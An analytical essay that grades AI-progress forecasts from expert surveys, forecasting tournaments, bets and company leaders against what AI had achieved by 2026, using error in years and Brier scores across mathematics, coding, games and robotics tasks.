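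On a lenient reading, the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge meet the forecast of finding and patching a flaw unaided, since they had repaired 43 planted flaws without human help by August 2025. Greg Kroah-Hartman's experiment of March 2026 comes closest to the strict wording. A very simple prompt gave him about 40 usable fixes for the Linux kernel, though some of those bugs may have had nothing to do with security.

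| Task and survey | Date reached, lenient reading | Date reached, strict reading | 50% date, aggregate forecast | Error, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (2016) | November 2025 | July 2026 at the latest | 2050 | 24 years too late |
| Theorems (2016) | October 2026 | Not reached | 2059 | 33 years too late |
| Serious vulnerability (2019) | May 2025 at the latest | Early 2026 | About 2025 | Less than a year too early |
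| Long-standing problem (2023) | May 2026 | October 2026 | 2050 | 24 years too late |
| Find and patch a flaw (2023) | August 2025 | March 2026 | About 2033 | 7 or 8 years too late |

Using the median answers instead of the aggregate forecast would make the errors for 2016 slightly larger, at about 25 years for the Putnam and 40 for the theorems. The 2019 respondents did much better, with dates five or six years too late for the Putnam and 15 to 17 years too late for the theorems, depending on how Zhang and colleagues combined the answers.

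Even under the strict reading of the theorem task, the 2016 forecast will have been 29 years too late if AI first picks its own publishable theorems in 2030.

Forecasters in 2019 gave the other security milestone, beating the best human team at DEF CON, a 50% chance of being reached by about 2028, so it isn't overdue yet.

### Scoring a single forecast

The gap in years doesn't reflect how confident the forecasters were. The Brier score does, and is calculated as $(p-o)^2$, where $p is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores $(0.10-1)^2=0.81$ and a 5% forecast scores 0.90. If it doesn't happen, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

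The ten-year forecasts from 2016 came due in May and June 2026, a few months before OpenAI's October release. That release still counts, because a task counted as feasible once a top lab could do it in less than a year. OpenAI did it by October, so it evidently could have done it within a year of June.

| Forecast | Median chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam within ten years, 2016 | 5% | 0.90 |
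| Theorems within ten years, 2016 | 5% | 0.90 |
| Theorems within ten years, 2019 | 12% | 0.77 |
| Putnam within ten years, 2019 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Serious vulnerability within ten years, 2019 | 80% | 0.04 |

These scores use the lenient reading of the theorem task. On the strict reading, the 2016 forecast for theorems would score 0.0025, among the best in the survey. How one reads "generating the theorems" almost entirely determines this score but barely changes the error in years.

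The scores for the 2019 forecasts are also biased in favor of people who gave high probabilities. These forecasts cover the ten years to 2029, and until then they can be scored only if the predicted event has happened. If AI had not yet found a serious flaw, the 80% forecast would still be open and would not appear in the table.

Using the mean of people's answers instead of the median improved the scores slightly. The mean chance given in 2016 was 17% for each of the two mathematics tasks, which scores 0.69.

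### How much does one surprise prove?

Even good forecasters should occasionally get a score as bad as 0.90. Someone who correctly gives each of twenty events a 5% chance should expect one of them to happen. They would score 0.90 on that event and 0.0025 on each of the other nineteen, for an excellent average of 0.05.

A single surprise is evidence in favour of a forecaster who thought the event more likely. If one forecaster gave the event a 5% chance and another gave it 50%, its occurrence favours the second by a factor of ten. Whether that should change anyone's mind depends on how much they trusted each forecaster before.

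It's tempting to treat the two mathematics tasks as two surprises and multiply. Two independent events with a 5% chance each would both happen only once in 400 times. But the general rule is

$$P(A \text{ and } B)=P(A)\times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

and a system that proves publishable theorems would very probably do well at the Putnam too. If the second factor is 80%, the chance of both is 4%, or one in 25. So the two results together are only slightly stronger evidence against the 2016 respondents than the theorems alone. The same caution applies to the many famous problems that AI solved in 2026, since much the same systems solved them within a few months.

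Better evidence about the respondents' judgement comes from the other 30 tasks, which also include games, robots, music and everyday questions.

### The tallies of 2022 and 2023

Zhang and colleagues judged that AI had publicly reached two of the 2016 milestones by January 2022. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon's Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The 2016 forecasts implied 3.92 successes by then, with a 95% range of 1 to 7, so the shortfall could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that language models could already do some of the other tasks, such as writing a history essay, but they knew of nobody who had run the tests.

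A year later, in February 2023, Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, went through all 32 tasks for *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). Levermore judged that AI had done ten of them, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The count had caught up with the experts' forecasts, which implied about nine.

The respondents' Brier score was 0.21. To test whether they had been generally too hopeful or too cautious, Levermore rescored the forecasts with different waiting times. The score worsened to 0.26 when all waits were made 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when they were made 1.5 times shorter. This suggests the respondents judged the overall pace about right.

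A score of 0.21 doesn't show that the forecasters knew which tasks would come first, because giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known in advance that 31% of the tasks (ten of 32) would be achieved, but the comparison shows that varying the forecasts from task to task helped little. Levermore was more positive, because randomly swapping the forecasts between tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, though this was a single random draw.

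The scoring method was also rather harsh. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had given a date for. A task with a 10% chance at five years and 50% at ten therefore counted as 10%, when the true figure was probably nearer 20%. AI had already achieved six tasks of this kind, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty.

The verdicts were open to dispute. Levermore changed two of them after publication, on StarCraft and on explaining a machine's moves in a game, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A reader of Levermore's who had played chess with ChatGPT found that it explained its moves well until it began to make impossible ones. Levermore also asked a history teacher to mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution. She gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but below the high grade the task required.

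Alexander graded the list independently a few months later and accepted the same ten tasks, plus the history essay. He judged six forecasts too early and six too late. The graders disagreed about a published result on the Atari task, which Zhang and colleagues had counted but neither Alexander nor Levermore accepted.

### The ten-year forecasts

In 2016, half of the respondents estimated the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years. The median probabilities add up to 12.9, which is the number of tasks expected to be feasible by then. This holds even when the tasks are linked, though links make the actual number more variable.

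The other half, who gave years, were more optimistic. Their median answers put nine tasks at 90% or more within ten years, another 19 at 50% or more, and three at 10%. Even with every chance rounded down to those figures, the expected total is 17.9 tasks. The survey therefore supports an expected number of about 13 or about 18, depending on how the question was asked.

The next table gives estimates of what was feasible by mid-2026. The years of success up to 2023 come from Alexander. "Not shown" means no public success is known, so a few of these tasks may have been feasible but not seriously attempted.

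| Task | Median chance within 10 years | Median years to 50% | Feasible by mid-2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | | | | |
| Translate an unknown language from one bilingual text | 20% | 20 | Doubtful | The standard is a team of experts |
| Translate speech after learning only from subtitled films | 30% | 10 | Doubtful | Labs have little reason to limit training this way |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 50% | 7 | Yes | Unmet in 2023, but language models are far better now |
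| Do phone banking as well as people | 40% | 6 | Doubtful | Must handle odd requests without annoying customers |
| Answer simple factual questions | 50% | 5 | Yes | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 10 | Yes | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 40% | 10 | Yes | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 25% | 7 | Yes | 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 1% | 30 | Not shown | No known case |
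| **Images and sound** | | | | |
| Sort images into new classes | 50% | 4.5 | Yes | 2021 |
| Recognise an object after one picture | 25% | 8 | Probably | General image models can do this, but "as well as a typical human" is hard to check |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | 10 | Yes | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 65% | 10 | Yes | 2022 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 10 | Probably | Artificial voices can pass as human, but experts are harder to fool |
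| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 27.5% | 10 | Probably | Programs make complete songs, and "good enough" needs no chart entry |
| Imitate a particular singer's new song | 60% | 10 | Probably | Programs can copy both style and voice |
| **Mathematics, code and science** | | | | |
| Prove publishable theorems | 5% | 50 | Probably | Yes, unless AI must choose the theorems |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | 35 | Yes | 2025 |
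| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | 5 | Yes | 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs | 50% | 10 | Yes | 2021 |
| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 20% | 10 | Probably | AI agents can run experiments and fit equations, but there is no standard test |
| **Games** | | | | |
| Win at Go after a human amount of practice | 10% | 8.5 | Not shown | No known success |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video | 70% | 5 | Not shown | DeepMind's AlphaStar came close in 2019 |
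| Play any game like a novice after ten minutes | 25% | 10 | Doubtful | General models play some games, often slowly |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 90% | 4 | Not shown | Unmet in 2023, with little effort from large labs |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 10 | Probably | Agent57 in 2020, though graders disagree |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 40% | 5 | Not shown | Unmet in 2023, and no known success since |
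| Explain a machine's moves | 30% | 10 | Yes | 2022, though with some doubt |
| Win at top-level poker | 70% | 3 | Yes | 2019 |
| **Robots** | | | | |
| Fold laundry like shop staff | 55% | 5.5 | Not shown | Robots can fold clothes, but the task also requires human speed |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 30% | 10 | Doubtful | Humanoid robots run road races, but the rivals here are the fastest people |
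| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 10 | Not shown | "Any" includes sets with thousands of small parts |

By this count, AI could do 13 of the 32 tasks and probably could do seven more. Five cases are doubtful, and seven tasks have no known success. A reasonable estimate is 20, though anything from 13 to 25 is defensible. Respondents who gave probabilities expected 12.9, and those who gave years expected about 18, so as a group they were either somewhat too cautious or about right.

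### Which tasks came early, and which late?

The near-agreement on the total hides large errors in opposite directions.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Expected within ten years | Feasible or probably feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Images and sound | 7 | 3.3 | 7 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Games | 8 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 0 |

AI did better than expected at everything except games and robotics. Levermore had noticed the same pattern in 2023, with writing and coding ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics behind them. AI had not yet reached either mathematics milestone, but the respondents hadn't expected it to for decades.

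AI could do six tasks four or five years before their median forecast date of 2026: writing simple Python, showing a scene from a new angle, transcribing speech, explaining a machine's moves, and answering two kinds of difficult question. Like the mathematics forecasts, these forecasts were too late, but by much less.

Respondents felt surest about some of the tasks that turned out to be late. Among people who gave years, the median respondent thought nine tasks were at least 90% likely within ten years. AI has clearly done four of them: poker, sorting numbers, grouping images and answering simple questions. The five it has not clearly done are Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry, phone banking and the 20-minute Atari test. If the 90% forecasts had been reliable, we would expect about one failure in nine.

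Some of these failures may reflect a lack of interest. AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European StarCraft server in 2019 without beating the very best, and a large lab might well have closed that gap if it had kept trying. The same could be true of Angry Birds. A lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for laundry, because a robot that folded clothes quickly and well would be worth a lot of money.

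Recent results with general AI models suggest that games are also difficult for AI in their own right. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's game Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. A month later, Anthropic's Fable finished a similar Pokémon game in about 50 hours. In the same year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, AI agents with software written specially for the card game Slay the Spire won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one.

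The respondents had almost no success in predicting the order in which tasks would become feasible. On average, they gave the 20 tasks that AI can do, or probably can, a 41% chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and the other 12 a 39% chance. If those 20 count as successes and the other 12 as failures, the Brier score over all 32 tasks is about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Counting only the 13 clear successes improves the score to 0.25, and counting the doubtful cases as successes worsens it to 0.38.

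The people who gave years did no better. With Levermore's rounding rule, their score was about 0.33, mainly because they were so confident about games and laundry. Their total was closer to the truth than the other group's, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

### The effect of picking the most striking misses

The two mathematics tasks account for the largest known errors in years, partly because a forecast of 2059 can already prove 33 years too late, while the forecast of 2020 for Angry Birds can so far be only six years too early, however badly the respondents misjudged the task. Comparing errors in years will make experts look more cautious than they were until the overdue tasks have had decades to run.

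News coverage also affects which forecasts people check. The Riemann hypothesis and the Linux kernel were in the news in late 2026, so people went back to what experts had expected of AI in mathematics and security. Few people had a reason to look up when experts had expected robots to fold laundry. Someone who picked only the forecasts about Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry and LEGO could use the same survey to argue that AI researchers exaggerate progress.

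One way to avoid this is to choose tasks by their forecasts, not their outcomes. Four of the 32 tasks had a median chance of 10% or less within ten years: the bestseller, the theorems, the Putnam, and Go with a human amount of practice. Their chances add up to 0.21, so the respondents thought AI would most likely do none of the four. AI did one for certain, and two if the theorems task doesn't require it to choose its own theorems. This is modest evidence that respondents were too sure about what AI could not do soon, since there are so few tasks and two of them are closely linked. Five of their nine most confident predictions of success failed, which suggests that they were also too sure about what AI could do soon.

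## Did later forecasters do better?

The surveys collected quick guesses, many about events decades away. From 2021, other people forecast AI progress under better conditions. Some could win money for accuracy, some had long records of good forecasts, and many looked only a year or two ahead. Most still underestimated AI in mathematics, although one large group was very close in its forecast for 2025. Several forecasts on other subjects were too high.

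### Prizes and skill in 2021

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One was MATH, the collection of school competition problems, on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. They predicted that the best MATH score would be 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but it was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

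They had not expected AI to pass 50% until June 2025. The progress took less than one year instead of the nearly four they expected, so their forecast was about four times too long. The 2016 survey's aggregate forecasts were too long by a similar factor for the Putnam and, on the lenient reading, for the theorems. Short-range forecasts have smaller errors in years, partly because they leave less room for large ones.

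The one-year miss was also partly due to luck. Google published its score of 50.3% on the last day that counted. If it had published a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 would still have been about three years late.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, so Steinhardt looked for forecasts without that limit. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI had already reached in 2022. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part in the Hypermind contest, thought his own forecast would probably still have been wrong with better software.

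These forecasters also expected too little progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams (57% predicted, 68% achieved), and somewhat too little on recognising actions in video. But they expected slightly too much on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether AI can still identify images that someone has altered to fool it.

### Forecasts made after the surprise

Steinhardt made his own forecast in July 2022, two and a half weeks after Google's result. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the Hypermind forecasters were reasonably close on MATH this time but again expected far too little progress on MMLU.

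The contest's rules made the MATH forecasts look a little better. The researchers who set the 69.6% record had also tried a method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data the rules excluded.

Steinhardt attributes the improvement to effort. In 2021 he had heard experts' views in hallway conversations, whereas in 2022 they wrote down numbers, with small sums at stake. He also suspects that experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. Both explanations seem plausible, but the Hypermind forecasters had been paid in 2021 too. A simpler explanation is that by 2022 everyone knew about the jump to 50%, and there was no jump as large the following year.

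### Superforecasters against experts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger test, a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of world events had been unusually accurate. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

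AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute also scored forecasts on three benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' chance | Experts' chance |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
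| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four, but this may be mostly because they had more recent information. In the first round, superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, when AI had already reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they missed Google's result, which came out shortly before the round closed. The AI experts seem to have known about it.

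Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. In climate technology, the experts did worse because they expected faster progress. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The AI experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but in their field this made them more accurate. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their advantage came from knowledge and how much from optimism about their own subject.

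The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The typical participant didn't beat either formula. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which suit such formulas, so the result isn't specific to AI.

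### Bets on the Olympiad and on research papers

The same Olympiad result settled a disagreement between Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, and Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. They argued about the Olympiad in November 2021, and Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

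Yudkowsky and Christiano staked one "bit" of credibility instead of money. A bit is the amount of evidence that doubles the odds of one view against another. An event provides that much evidence if one person thought it twice as likely as the other did. Yudkowsky won, but he had only said that gold was more likely than Christiano thought, not that he expected it. The Brier scores for their forecasts and the tournament's are close.

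| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | More than 16% | Below 0.71 |

All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Christiano did say in advance that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Few other forecasters in this period committed to an update like this.

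At least one person was bolder. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made with Michael Vassar when GPT-4 was the leading model. AI's gold medals came in July 2025, before the deadline.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet about a much harder task in March 2025. He gave Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. This condition is closer to the strict reading of the 2016 theorem task than to the lenient one. At those odds, Litt would lose money on average if AI's chance of success were above 25%, so he presumably thought it was lower. In February 2026, he wrote that he expected to lose the bet.

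### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reviewed their answers.

| Subject | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a strong human result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
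| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The final median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate largely because many respondents had already seen the biggest jump in scores, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that people can predict progress in mathematics a year ahead. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median forecast made before that announcement was for less than 24% by the end of 2025, so AI had passed it a year early. People who answered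 later gave much higher figures.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Few respondents explained their answers, but based on those who did, Epoch AI guesses that some thought the puzzles sounded hard and didn't look at the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The forecasts for SWE-Bench were seven points too high, so scores on benchmarks close to programming don't always exceed expectations.

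The respondents were not typical. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected them later.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, came third of the 421 respondents. She answered a week before the o3 announcement and overestimated AI on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Planned Obsolescence reports that her biggest error was on revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion. Her new forecasts in January 2026 included an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that summer's Olympiad, which it did.

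By August she judged that AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. It was well ahead of schedule in mathematics and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. She had also given an 80% chance that AI would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence found no documented case of this, though AI might have managed it with enough preparation. She had given a 20% chance to AI organising a wedding, which still looked far off.

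In the spring of 2026, AI nearly reached the level forecast for the end of the year while the forecasters were still being surveyed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by December, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

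### The Millennium problems

Forecasts about famous open problems were much further off than those about benchmarks. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers repeated the question about long-standing mathematical problems. Their median date for AI solving one was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. The aggregate forecast in 2023 had been about 2050, so the later respondents gave no earlier a date despite having more recent evidence.

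A year later, forecasts had changed a lot. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030 at about 20%, and experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figure. However, a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute said so. Clay waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if everyone is sure the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it therefore can't count before September 2028.

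Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained how he had dealt with this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The two-year rule practically excluded 2027, so he gave it 2%. For 2030 he said 40%, twice the median. His biggest influence was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland wasn't sure whether to treat this as hype. Hassabis's estimate was only a few months too early, although a rival company produced the proof.

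Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who later joined the same panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off". He is right if he meant the proof itself. But if he was answering the panel's question, even 7% was too high, because Clay's rule means the answer for 2027 will be no. A forecast on that question can therefore score very well even if the forecaster badly misjudged what AI was about to do.

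### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. The scenario also included dozens of checkable details about 2025, which its authors graded in early 2026. They concluded that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress they expected in 12 months would take about 18.

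Some predictions were closer than that. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a total of 75% when it averages over individual predictions instead of categories. AI Futures Project was grading its own work, but it chose the less flattering figure as its headline. AI 2027 had also presented its scenario as the most likely course of events, not as a median, and its authors' median dates were later.

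During 2025 they pushed their expected dates back further, which soon looked like a mistake. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used an estimate by METR to calculate that AI was now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. METR's estimate is rough, since it covers a single company and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Still, the same people predicted more progress than occurred in 2025 and, if METR's estimate is right, less than occurred by the autumn of 2026.

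Company leaders have a worse reputation as forecasters, and some of their predictions deserve it. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website without named authors, had graded five well-known predictions by August 2026 and counted four as wrong. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016, the year of the first survey, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The website counted one prediction as correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

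One success in five is a poor record, but the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to be extreme. Some of the verdicts also depend on wording. Companies were already using programming agents in 2025, for example, and it is debatable whether that amounts to joining the workforce. Most of these predictions gave a date but no probability, so a leader who thought something 40% likely and said it would happen gets the same mark as one who was certain.

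### Which groups came closest?

In October 2026 Todd compared many of these forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months to arrive. By his account, *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

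This order comes from one period, in which AI progress sped up. People who always expect rapid progress will look best in such a period, even without special insight, and would rank last in a slower one. Company leaders also have the advantage of knowing about unreleased models, but they have a reason to exaggerate because they gain from exciting investors and customers. Todd himself argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he had something to gain from finding that others were too cautious, though he counts his own forecasts among the failures.

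His clearest miss was on FrontierMath. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, so the wait was again about a quarter as long as he expected. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the median forecast of AI Digest's 421 respondents for the end of 2025 on the same benchmark. He had also seen more recent results than they had, and his forecast allowed a longer period for AI to improve.

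He made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. He expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is one of the few people he credits with predicting the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

Revenue forecasts were generally too low. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high, which would be his only overestimate. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by the autumn of 2026, and he judges that they were right.

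## Why did progress in mathematics and code outrun the forecasts?

The researchers who predicted in 2016 that AI was 50 years away from proving publishable theorems also expected robots to fold laundry within six years. Excessive caution can't explain all their errors, because they were too optimistic about laundry, LEGO and several games.

The errors about computer code were smaller than those about mathematics, and the 2019 forecast for finding one serious flaw was about right.

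Some of the contrast would appear even if the 32 dates had been assigned to the tasks at random. The task given 50 years would probably be achieved earlier than forecast, and the one given four years later than forecast. Mathematics had some of the latest dates on the list, so it had the most room to beat its forecasts.

Comparing tasks with the same forecast avoids this problem. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years. By mid-2026 AI could do, or probably could do, 11 of the 13 that need no robot, but neither of the two that need one (the 5-kilometre race and the LEGO sets). Two tasks are a very small sample, but AI also still couldn't do the laundry task, which needs a robot too and had an even shorter forecast. So the kind of task probably does matter.

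### Quick guesses

The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues took about 12 minutes, and a third of the people asked had thought "very little" or "a little" about when machines would match humans at everything. Presumably even more had given little thought to when machines would prove theorems.

The clearest sign of weak opinions is that the forecasts for the end of human work contradicted each other. One group's aggregate forecast for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2061, while another group's forecast for every *occupation* was 2138. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Among respondents who gave probabilities, AI Impacts found a median chance of 10% within 20 years for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

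The gap remained in 2022 (2060 for tasks against 2164 for occupations) and in 2023 (2047 against 2116), so it wasn't an accident of one small sample. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. People in the occupations group first had to consider four particular jobs and name another that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. They may also have pictured physical work, or thought about when employers would adopt the machines. Only the tasks group was told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

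Alexander thinks that many respondents formed an opinion on the spot, as people do in polls where changing one word changes the result. The 2022 survey supports this. Its respondents predicted that AI would win at poker at the World Series level in 2027, although a program had beaten top players in 2019. They also expected AI to need between four and ten years to do five tasks that ChatGPT could do three months after the survey closed. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

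People with no clear idea when a technology will arrive may also fall back on a standard answer. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested that this answer is usually between 10 and 50 years. He reasoned that less than 10 feels too soon when nobody can see a path to the technology, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless one can name a specific obstacle. The median forecast for theorems was at the top of that range.

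Hasty answers therefore explain why the forecasts had such large errors and ranked the tasks so poorly, but not why, among tasks with the same forecast, those that needed a robot were achieved last.

### Judging tasks by how hard people find them

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old's perception and movement, an observation now called *Moravec's paradox*. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them well without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning, on this account, is so recent that we are still bad at it, which is why we find it hard.

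Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which few people can do, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which anyone can do. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

If the respondents used human difficulty as their guide, they would have expected AI to prove theorems later than it did and do laundry sooner than it did, and their forecasts contained both errors. But they can't have relied on it completely, because they expected AI to beat the world's best poker and StarCraft players within five years, and both are very hard for people to do.

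Moravec's paradox also fits only part of the record. By mid-2026 AI could do, or probably could do, all seven of the survey's tasks involving images and sound, several of which require the kind of perception that Moravec considered hard for machines. And no robot is known to have run 5 kilometres faster than the best human runners, although that is hard for people too.

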